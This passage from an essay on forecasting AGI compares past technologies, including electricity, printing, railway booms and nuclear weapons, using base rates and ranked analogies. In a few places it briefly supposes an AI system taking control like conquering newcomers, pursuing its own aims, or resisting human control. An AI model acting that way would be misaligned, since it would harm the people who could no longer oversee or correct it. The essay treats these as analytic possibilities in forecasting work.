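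| Participants asked for analogies | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Could think of none | 34% |
| Thought of one | 38% |
| Thought of two or more | 56% |
| Thought of two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

A single analogy added very little to forecast accuracy. Green and Armstrong give the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine because they thought the site resembled Milford Haven in Wales. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

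People with several analogies may have forecast better partly because they knew more about the subject or tried harder, and Green and Armstrong did not assign participants to methods at random. But long experience as a conflict specialist did not improve accuracy, so general expertise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 60 per cent figure also comes from only 23 forecasts.

Participants also used their own analogies poorly. They made 22 forecasts that contradicted the analogies they had listed, and only 25 per cent of those were right. Forecasting the outcome their analogies pointed to would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Confidence was no guide to accuracy either. In a related study of unaided judgement, experts were right in 28 per cent of their high-confidence forecasts and 41 per cent of their low-confidence ones, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts,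 O.R. Study Says*.

A base rate can correct a group's optimism about its own plans. Green and Armstrong retell how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed a school course with a small team in Israel, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member about similar projects, and he recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and none had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the course.

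In a much larger study, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political and economic forecasts from 284 experts. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, were more accurate than most of the experts. From 2011 to 2015 he helped run a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. Volunteers who had about an hour of training, which taught them to start from a base rate, were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those who had none. The training also covered other techniques, so base rates may account for only part of the improvement.

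These results do not transfer directly to unprecedented events. Most of the tournament questions closed within about a year, and many concerned elections, ceasefires and other events that happen often enough to have a base rate. Green and Armstrong's best forecasters had direct experience of a similar case, whereas nobody alive has experienced the Industrial Revolution. Their participants also chose from a list that included the right answer. Forecasters of AGI have no such list, and the outcome may be one nobody has thought of.

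### How often technologies jump ahead

Technological change is a better source of base rates for AI than strikes or elections. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for occasions when a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its earlier trend. According to its 2019 description of the method, the group collected about ninety suggestions, many of them from Facebook, the question site Quora and personal contacts. It then looked for measures with enough historical data and ended up with 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length and the strength of chess programs.

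AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early the new level arrived:

size of jump = (new level − last level) ÷ past yearly progress − years since last level

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. At that rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. For trends that grow by a constant percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms.

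*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found that 15 had at least one jump equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. In 12 of the 38 (32 per cent), the trend before the jump was clear enough to make the jump convincing. The paper attributes the convincing jumps to ten events, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb.

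The atomic bomb produced one of the largest jumps above a past trend. Weight for weight, explosives had improved over about a thousand years from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. At the old rate of two doublings per thousand years, that jump of about 11 doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

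The same weapons brought no clear improvement in cost. In 2014 prices, an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost roughly $10,000 a ton. With development and factories included, the first nine bombs cost about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, partly because the figure for TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. But it shows that a forecaster who correctly predicts a sudden leap in what a technology can do could still be wrong to expect a similar leap in value for money. An AI model might likewise suddenly become able to do a new task, but at a price few customers would pay.

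Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have a different jump in mind, in which a single pile of nuclear fuel changes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as more fuel is added. That comparison is about whether AI research could start to sustain itself, and the long record of explosives doesn't help estimate how likely this is.

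The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic trend implied ships of unlimited size by about the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for some forty years.

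Forecasters could have predicted some jumps by watching a different trend. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing time until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by following the range and speed of aircraft, but not by looking only at past Atlantic crossings.

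### Why the survey exaggerates the rate

AI Impacts chose its cases by looking for jumps, so 32 per cent is too high for technology in general. AI Impacts describes the figure as at best an upper bound. To see how large the bias could be, suppose that 40 of 1,000 technological trends, or 4 per cent, contain a large jump. People remember dramatic changes, so they suggest 12 of those 40 trends for the survey and only 26 of the other 960. Of the 38 trends in the survey, 32 per cent then contain a large jump, which is eight times the true rate.

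Grace's survey also contains less independent evidence than its number of trends suggests, because four of its ten events come from three closely related measures of how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic.

For a typical trend in the survey, the chance of a large, convincing jump was about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent a decade. At that rate, someone who follows 100 independent measures of AI progress should expect about one large jump every ten years, but a jump in the one measure that matters for a particular forecast would still be unlikely. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in its two AI trends, chess strength up to 2018 and an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012, but two short records are little evidence about later AI.

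Jumps may be more useful as a sign that faster progress will follow. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature at which superconductors carry electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a sudden advance and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. But after pyramid builders raised the record height for a structure to 146.5 metres in about a century, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Grace considers the link between jumps and faster progress a quick observation that needs checking.

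### The records of past forecasters

Some of the most able economists in history failed to foresee the Industrial Revolution. The historian E. A. Wrigley notes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all dismissed the possibility of such a change. They reasoned that because the supply of land is fixed, wages and profits would fall as an economy grew, until growth stopped. Ricardo wrote in 1817 that "the laws of nature" would make this halt permanent.

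The argument applied to industry as well as farming, because industry used wool, leather and wood. In a VoxEU column, Wrigley calculates that making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with woodland. The economists' forecast also agreed with the historical record. Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* points out that earlier periods of industrial growth, notably in the Netherlands, had ended much as the economists described.

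Smith and Ricardo had a good base rate and a plausible mechanism but were still wrong, because coal removed the limit their argument depended on. By 1817 Britain already got most of its energy from coal, so Ricardo could have seen that the limit was weakening. But this famous mistake does not show that forecasters usually underestimate change, because we are less likely to remember the opposite mistake, such as a prediction of endless growth for the seventeenth-century Netherlands.

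A long list of forecasts gives a fairer picture of accuracy than one famous error. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. In computing and communications, about 80 per cent were correct. The underlying components in those fields improved unusually steadily, which makes extrapolation easier. Extrapolation may work less well for genome design, where biological surprises repeatedly caused delays.

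Recent AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in particular fields and others superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

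Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Superforecasters may have relied too much on the slower progress of earlier years, but one result isn't enough to show why they were wrong.

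*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In it, AI takes over most of AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the scenario's own team, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development expected after 24 months would take 37. The forecast was still much closer to events than a prediction of no rapid progress would have been. The AI Futures Project explains in a comment on its blog that it had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because a METR study that found AI tools slowed them down had not yet appeared.

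Hit rates are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A forecaster could have scored higher by predicting only what everyone already expected. Forecasts with probabilities are easier to judge, since events given a 20 per cent chance should happen about a fifth of the time. But that test needs many forecasts, so it can't be applied to a forecast of a one-time event such as the arrival of AGI.

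### Which reference class should AGI belong to?

Any event belongs to many classes, and each may have a different base rate. This is the reference-class problem. A life insurer can reduce the problem by using a narrower class, such as fifty-year-old smokers with high blood pressure, because it has records of thousands of such people. But a forecaster of AGI who narrows the class soon runs out of cases.

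Even a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on where the record begins. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened in n attempts. If each year counts as one attempt, with the same unknown chance of success, then:

chance within the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

AI became a field of research in 1956. Counting each of the 70 years since then as a failure gives a 22 per cent chance of AGI within the next 20 years. Someone who thinks that serious attempts began in 2012, when neural networks greatly improved image recognition, would count only 14 failures and get 57 per cent. Both figures come from the same formula, which includes no information about what AI can now do.

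The choice of class makes an even larger difference to forecasts of what happens afterwards. Here are three possibilities for the world 20 years after AGI arrives:

| Reference class | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Income per person is about 50% higher, because growth stays near 2% a year while firms adapt |
| New modes of economic growth | Farming, industry | Output is about 87 times as large, if growth quickly reaches 25% a year |
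| Newcomers that took control | Humans among the apes, the Spanish in Mexico | People may no longer decide how the economy develops |

A forecaster could give each class a weight, but reporting the two possibilities separately, with their probabilities, would be more useful than relying on the average. With 80 per cent of the weight on the first class and 20 per cent on the second, the average is an economy roughly 18 times its original size, which is unlikely under either class.

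The weight a forecaster gives each class of precedents can't come from counting past cases, because each class contains different cases. It depends on whether the forecaster expects AI to leave important tasks to people, replace nearly all labour or pursue its own aims. Forecasters could agree on every historical fact and still make very different forecasts.

Green and Armstrong's procedure could at least make it harder to choose a reference class to suit a conclusion. A forecaster would list several classes, write down how each is like and unlike AGI, and rate the similarities before working out what each class implies.

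## Which historical analogies tell us most, and which least?

Green and Armstrong asked forecasters to score past cases for similarity, but a forecaster still has to decide which similarities count. A long list of similarities isn't enough. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He knew that metal points attracted laboratory electricity, and correctly guessed that they would attract lightning too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets also orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they were inhabited too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) discusses both arguments and explains why counting similarities cannot separate good analogies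 from bad ones.

### Shared causes and surface likeness

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argues that analogies carry over relations between things, not their appearance. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else, whether or not both are cylindrical. Gentner calls a comparison based only on looks a "mere appearance match". She adds that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, such as the forces that keep planets in orbit.

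A closer analogy can be weaker evidence. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might also live on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but the argument is stronger for the warmer Mars because cold hinders life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that a forecaster must ask whether a shared feature helped to produce the outcome or worked against it.

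In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse argued that an analogy needs a causal link, in the source case, between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. She also rejected an analogy if the target lacked one of the essential causes. In 2010, Paul Bartha proposed judging each argument separately. An advocate explains what connected the similarities to the outcome in the source, and a critic looks for a difference in the target that would break that connection.

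A past case supports a prediction only if whatever produced the outcome then is also at work now, and surface likeness adds nothing. This rule is a little too strict for science in general. Franklin knew of no cause linking his twelve similarities to the attraction of metal points, but he could test his analogy by flying a kite. Forecasters of AGI can't run such an experiment, and they have too few cases to rely on correlation alone.

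Some analogies make an idea probable, while others only make it worth investigating. Kokotajlo's analogy to the conquistadors, for example, may show that a small force can sometimes overcome a large one without showing that an AI system is likely to do so.

### How officials misuse familiar cases

Officials who reason from history often skip this check. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to study the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He concludes that three comparisons explain the choices officials made: Korea, where the United States had stopped a communist invasion; Munich, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler in 1938; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. Others give at least as much weight to President Johnson's fear of being seen at home as soft on communism. If they are right,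 the analogies were partly an excuse.

In October 1964, George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out how Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea had a stable government, the United Nations had backed its defence, and it faced an army crossing a border rather than an insurgency. These conditions had made the Korean intervention work, but Ball lost the argument.

Such mistakes may arise partly from how memory works. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports that people in experiments tended to recall past cases that looked like the present one on the surface, though other researchers later disputed this. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) suggests that surface resemblance and ease of recall both led the Obama administration to compare Afghanistan with Vietnam.

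Each decision can then become the precedent for another. According to FPRI (2016), a foreign policy institute in Philadelphia, comparisons with the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, which influenced the response to Libya in 2011, which in turn influenced policy on Syria. Analogies in technology forecasting can build on each other in the same way. David compared computers with the dynamo, and computers did raise productivity after a delay. Many people now apply the pattern to AI with more confidence than two cases justify.

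Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a Harvard course for officials on the uses of history. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends that, before acting on an analogy, officials list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one, and separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. NASA lists the same steps in an outline on using history to make decisions.

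Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new information would change decision-makers' minds. They take the question from the swine flu scare of 1976, when a soldier died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic and American health officials proposed to vaccinate the whole country. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked his fellow advisers what would change their minds, such as where or when further outbreaks occurred, but nobody answered. The pandemic never came, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people before stopping because some developed a paralysing illness.

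Anyone who expects AI to follow an old pattern should be able to answer Alexander's question. In answer, Makrehchi suggests that evidence for a break would include AI systems that substantially improve their own training without human oversight, and changes that overwhelm labour markets, schools and courts within months, whereas earlier changes gave them years to adapt. He sets no numerical thresholds, so two forecasters could still read the same evidence differently.

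### Electricity, cause by cause

Electricity took about forty years to raise American factory productivity substantially. To apply the test, we have to check each cause of that delay separately.

| Cause of the delay | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Managers had to reorganise production | Yes. Programmers write far more code with AI but release only moderately more software |
| Firms needed trained workers and new procedures | Yes. Hospitals without enough specialists gained little from electronic records |
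| Owners had serviceable buildings full of shafts and belts | Mostly not. AI runs on computers and phones that people already own, though old software can be hard to connect |
| Power was expensive until regional stations replaced private generators | Partly. AI also needs huge investment in supply, but a few companies make it on behalf of all their customers |
| Wages rose after mass immigration ended, which encouraged employers to change their methods | Unclear. AI has had no comparable shock so far |

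We can't turn the table into a number of years, because the causes overlapped. Suppose rebuilding took 30 years and reorganisation took 15. If firms could reorganise only after rebuilding, removing the need to rebuild would cut the delay from 45 years to 15. If they did both at once, the delay would fall from 30 years to 15. If they did both at once but reorganisation was instead the slower task, removing the need to rebuild would save no time.

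Britain electrified its factories without matching American productivity growth, so AI could likewise reach every office within a few years and still take much longer to raise productivity.

But this reasoning works better for today's AI than for AGI, which could do much of the redesigning itself. The strongest connection in the table therefore does not hold for AGI. Firms would still have to persuade customers, get regulators' permission and settle who is liable for mistakes, but these are weaker reasons to expect a delay of decades.

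The comparison between electrification and genome design works best for old factories, which can delay the adoption of a new technology. A chemical company with a working refinery has little reason to replace it with tanks of engineered yeast. Electrification had no close counterpart to the slow testing of organisms.

### The printing press

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, prefer to compare AI with writing and printing, which also extended what people could do with knowledge. They model AI's contribution as a multiplier on mental capacity and effort, but don't estimate how much printing contributed. In their formula, a shortage of one input doesn't cap output, so enough AI would bring unlimited output even if accessible knowledge stopped growing.

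The economist Jeremiah Dittmar estimated the effect of printing on town growth in a 2011 article. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, and by 1500 more than 200 European towns had a press. Dittmar found that towns with an early press grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar towns, although they had grown no faster before printing. Printers might have chosen towns with good prospects, so he also used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect. The first printers had learned their trade there and tended to settle nearby, so some towns got a press early for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

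The 60 per cent effect is smaller than it sounds. If a town without a press grew from 10,000 people to 13,000 over the century, a similar town with one would have reached 14,800, which is yearly growth of 0.39 per cent instead of 0.26. Some of the extra residents must have moved from other towns, so the gain for Europe as a whole was probably even smaller. In England, productivity did not begin to grow until around 1600, some 150 years after Gutenberg.

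Dittmar's explanation is that books were expensive to transport, so their benefits stayed close to the press. Merchants there could buy new textbooks on arithmetic and bookkeeping, and printers, scholars and traders met in the same workshops. An AI model can answer someone on another continent almost as easily as someone next door, so the press gives little reason to expect AI's gains to stay in the cities that build it. Unlike the press, which only copied books, AGI would also do the writing and the thinking behind it.

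The printing press may be a more useful analogy for how hard a technology is to control. The Catholic Church issued its first general index of forbidden books in 1559, but printers in Protestant cities kept publishing the banned books. Governments that try to suppress an open-weight AI model would have the same difficulty with copies abroad.

### Railway and telecoms booms

People who expect an AI crash usually have railways or the internet in mind. During Britain's railway mania, railway investment reached about 7 per cent of GDP in 1847. Share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built roughly a third of the lines Parliament had authorised. Yet the network grew from about 2,400 miles to over 6,000 in those five years, and railways soon provided most of steam's contribution to productivity.

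In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable with similar optimism. The industry repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and eightfold at the actual rate. WorldCom, one of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002, when most of the new fibre was carrying no traffic. Internet companies later used the cheap capacity.

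Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI, and planned considerably more for 2026. The 2025 total was about 1.3 per cent of American GDP, close to the share that telecoms companies invested in 2000 and well below the share of its GDP that Britain spent on railways in 1847.

The conditions that caused the earlier losses seem to be present in AI too. Several companies are building at once, each must commit money years before it knows what customers will pay, and some justify the expense with growth rates that can't continue for long. Unlike the railway companies, the largest AI investors have big profits from other businesses, which makes them less likely to go bankrupt, though some have begun to borrow heavily.

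An AI bust is less certain to leave something useful behind, because that depends on how long the equipment lasts. Railway lines and fibre remained useful for decades, and engineers could increase a fibre cable's capacity by replacing only the equipment at its ends. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, a buyer could match a five-year-old AI chip for a quarter of its original price. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but chips and servers make up much of the cost.

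The railway and fibre booms do not help much in estimating AI's effect on growth. Investors lost money on networks that proved valuable, so a crash would not show that AI had failed, nor does high spending show that it will succeed. For genome design, the collapse in Zymergen's and Ginkgo's value is a closer precedent, but those companies left behind strains, data and know-how rather than a network that anyone could use.

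### False reassurance and false alarm

Brianna Rosen, who runs a cyber policy programme at Oxford, argues that earlier technological revolutions are poor guides to AI's speed and scale, according to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. The article adds that such comparisons create a false sense of security, because people feel they already know how to handle another big change. The test supports part of this warning. Societies eventually coped with textile machines, but Parliament took about sixty years to restrict child labour in the mills. This precedent is reassuring only if societies have a similar amount of time to adapt to AI.

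People have repeatedly said that the technology of their own time was unlike any before it. In Plato's account, Socrates warned that writing would destroy memory. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists told President Johnson that computers and automated machines were about to break the link between jobs and income, but American employment rose by about a quarter over the next ten years. *Applied History*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats both "unprecedented" and "just like" as snap judgements that studying history should correct.

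This record is a good reason to distrust unsupported claims that AI is unique. But Ricardo was confident that nothing fundamental would change, and he was wrong. The 1964 warning was wrong because computers then could do only tasks that a programmer could spell out. AGI by definition would not have that limitation, so the earlier mistake tells us little about whether a similar warning about AGI would also be wrong.

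### Ranking the analogies

The table applies the same test to ten comparisons. The verdicts are judgements.

| Analogy | Shared mechanism | Main break | Verdict for AGI | Verdict for genome design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Cheap calculation leaves slower tasks as the limit | AGI could do tasks nobody can write rules for | Good while important tasks still need people | Good for reading DNA, poor for writing and testing it |
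| Electricity | Users gain after they reorganise | AGI could plan the reorganisation | Good for current AI, weaker for AGI | Fair, because old plants compete with new ones |
| Industrial Revolution | Coal relieved a shortage of land, and machines replaced whole trades | Labour has more uses than land had | Good on who loses, suggestive on growth | Weak |
| Railway and telecoms booms | Investors build ahead of demand | Chips lose value sooner than track or fibre | Good on investors' losses only | Fair on share prices |
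| Printing press | Cheap copies spread knowledge | A press can't write | Weak, except on controlling copies | Weak |
| The horse | Machines take over all of a worker's tasks | People vote and own property | Useful only if robots also do physical work | None |
| Nuclear weapons | Inspectors can track a scarce input | Chips have many ordinary uses | Fair on checking an agreement | Weak, because materials are common |
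| Recombinant DNA and modified crops | Scientists, regulators and the public can delay use | AI is already on sale and needs no field trials | Fair on short pauses | The best available |
| East India Company | Owners hesitate to stop a profitable agent | Its staff could refuse orders | Fair on slow oversight | None |
| Conquest by small forces | A newcomer gains power through allies | People own the computers AI needs | Shows a possibility, not a probability | None |

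An analogy that helps with one question can be useless for another, so the next table ranks the analogies for AGI separately on each question. A rank of 1 marks the most informative comparison, and a dash marks one that adds almost nothing.

| Analogy | Speed of adoption | Distribution of gains | Size of growth effect | Control or reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
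| Electricity | 2 | 5 | 3 | – |
| Industrial Revolution | 5 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Railway and telecoms booms | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Printing press | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| The horse | – | 3 | – | – |
| Nuclear weapons | – | – | – | 1 |
| Recombinant DNA and modified crops | 4 | – | – | 3 |
| East India Company | – | – | – | 2 |
| Conquest by small forces | – | – | – | 4 |

Computers are the most informative analogy for growth because the falling share of business income that pays for them is direct evidence of weak links (tasks that limit output even when others improve), and physical work could remain a weak link after AGI. If robots removed that limit too, the Industrial Revolution would become the most informative analogy for growth, because coal is the best case of an economy escaping its main limit. For the distribution of gains, the Industrial Revolution is already more informative than computers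 because so many hand spinners lost their work.

The best analogy for control, nuclear weapons, is much weaker than the best analogy for adoption. Nuclear inspectors deal with governments and measurable materials, and uranium and warheads don't try to avoid inspection. Governments have cut the world's warheads to roughly 12,000, about a sixth of the peak, but nobody can recall an AI model once other people have downloaded it. The nuclear case can help people design an agreement about chips, but it is no evidence of whether they could control an AI system that resisted them.

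The order is different for genome design. Recombinant DNA and modified crops are the best guides to adoption and control, because biologists still face living materials, slow tests, regulators and public opposition. They are also the best guides to how gains are distributed, which depended on where farmers could plant the seeds. No comparison in the table is a good guide to how much genome design would add to economic growth. Even earlier biotechnology is only a partial precedent for reversibility, because most modified crops depend on farmers to sow them again each year, while a microbe designed to survive in the wild would not need human help to persist.
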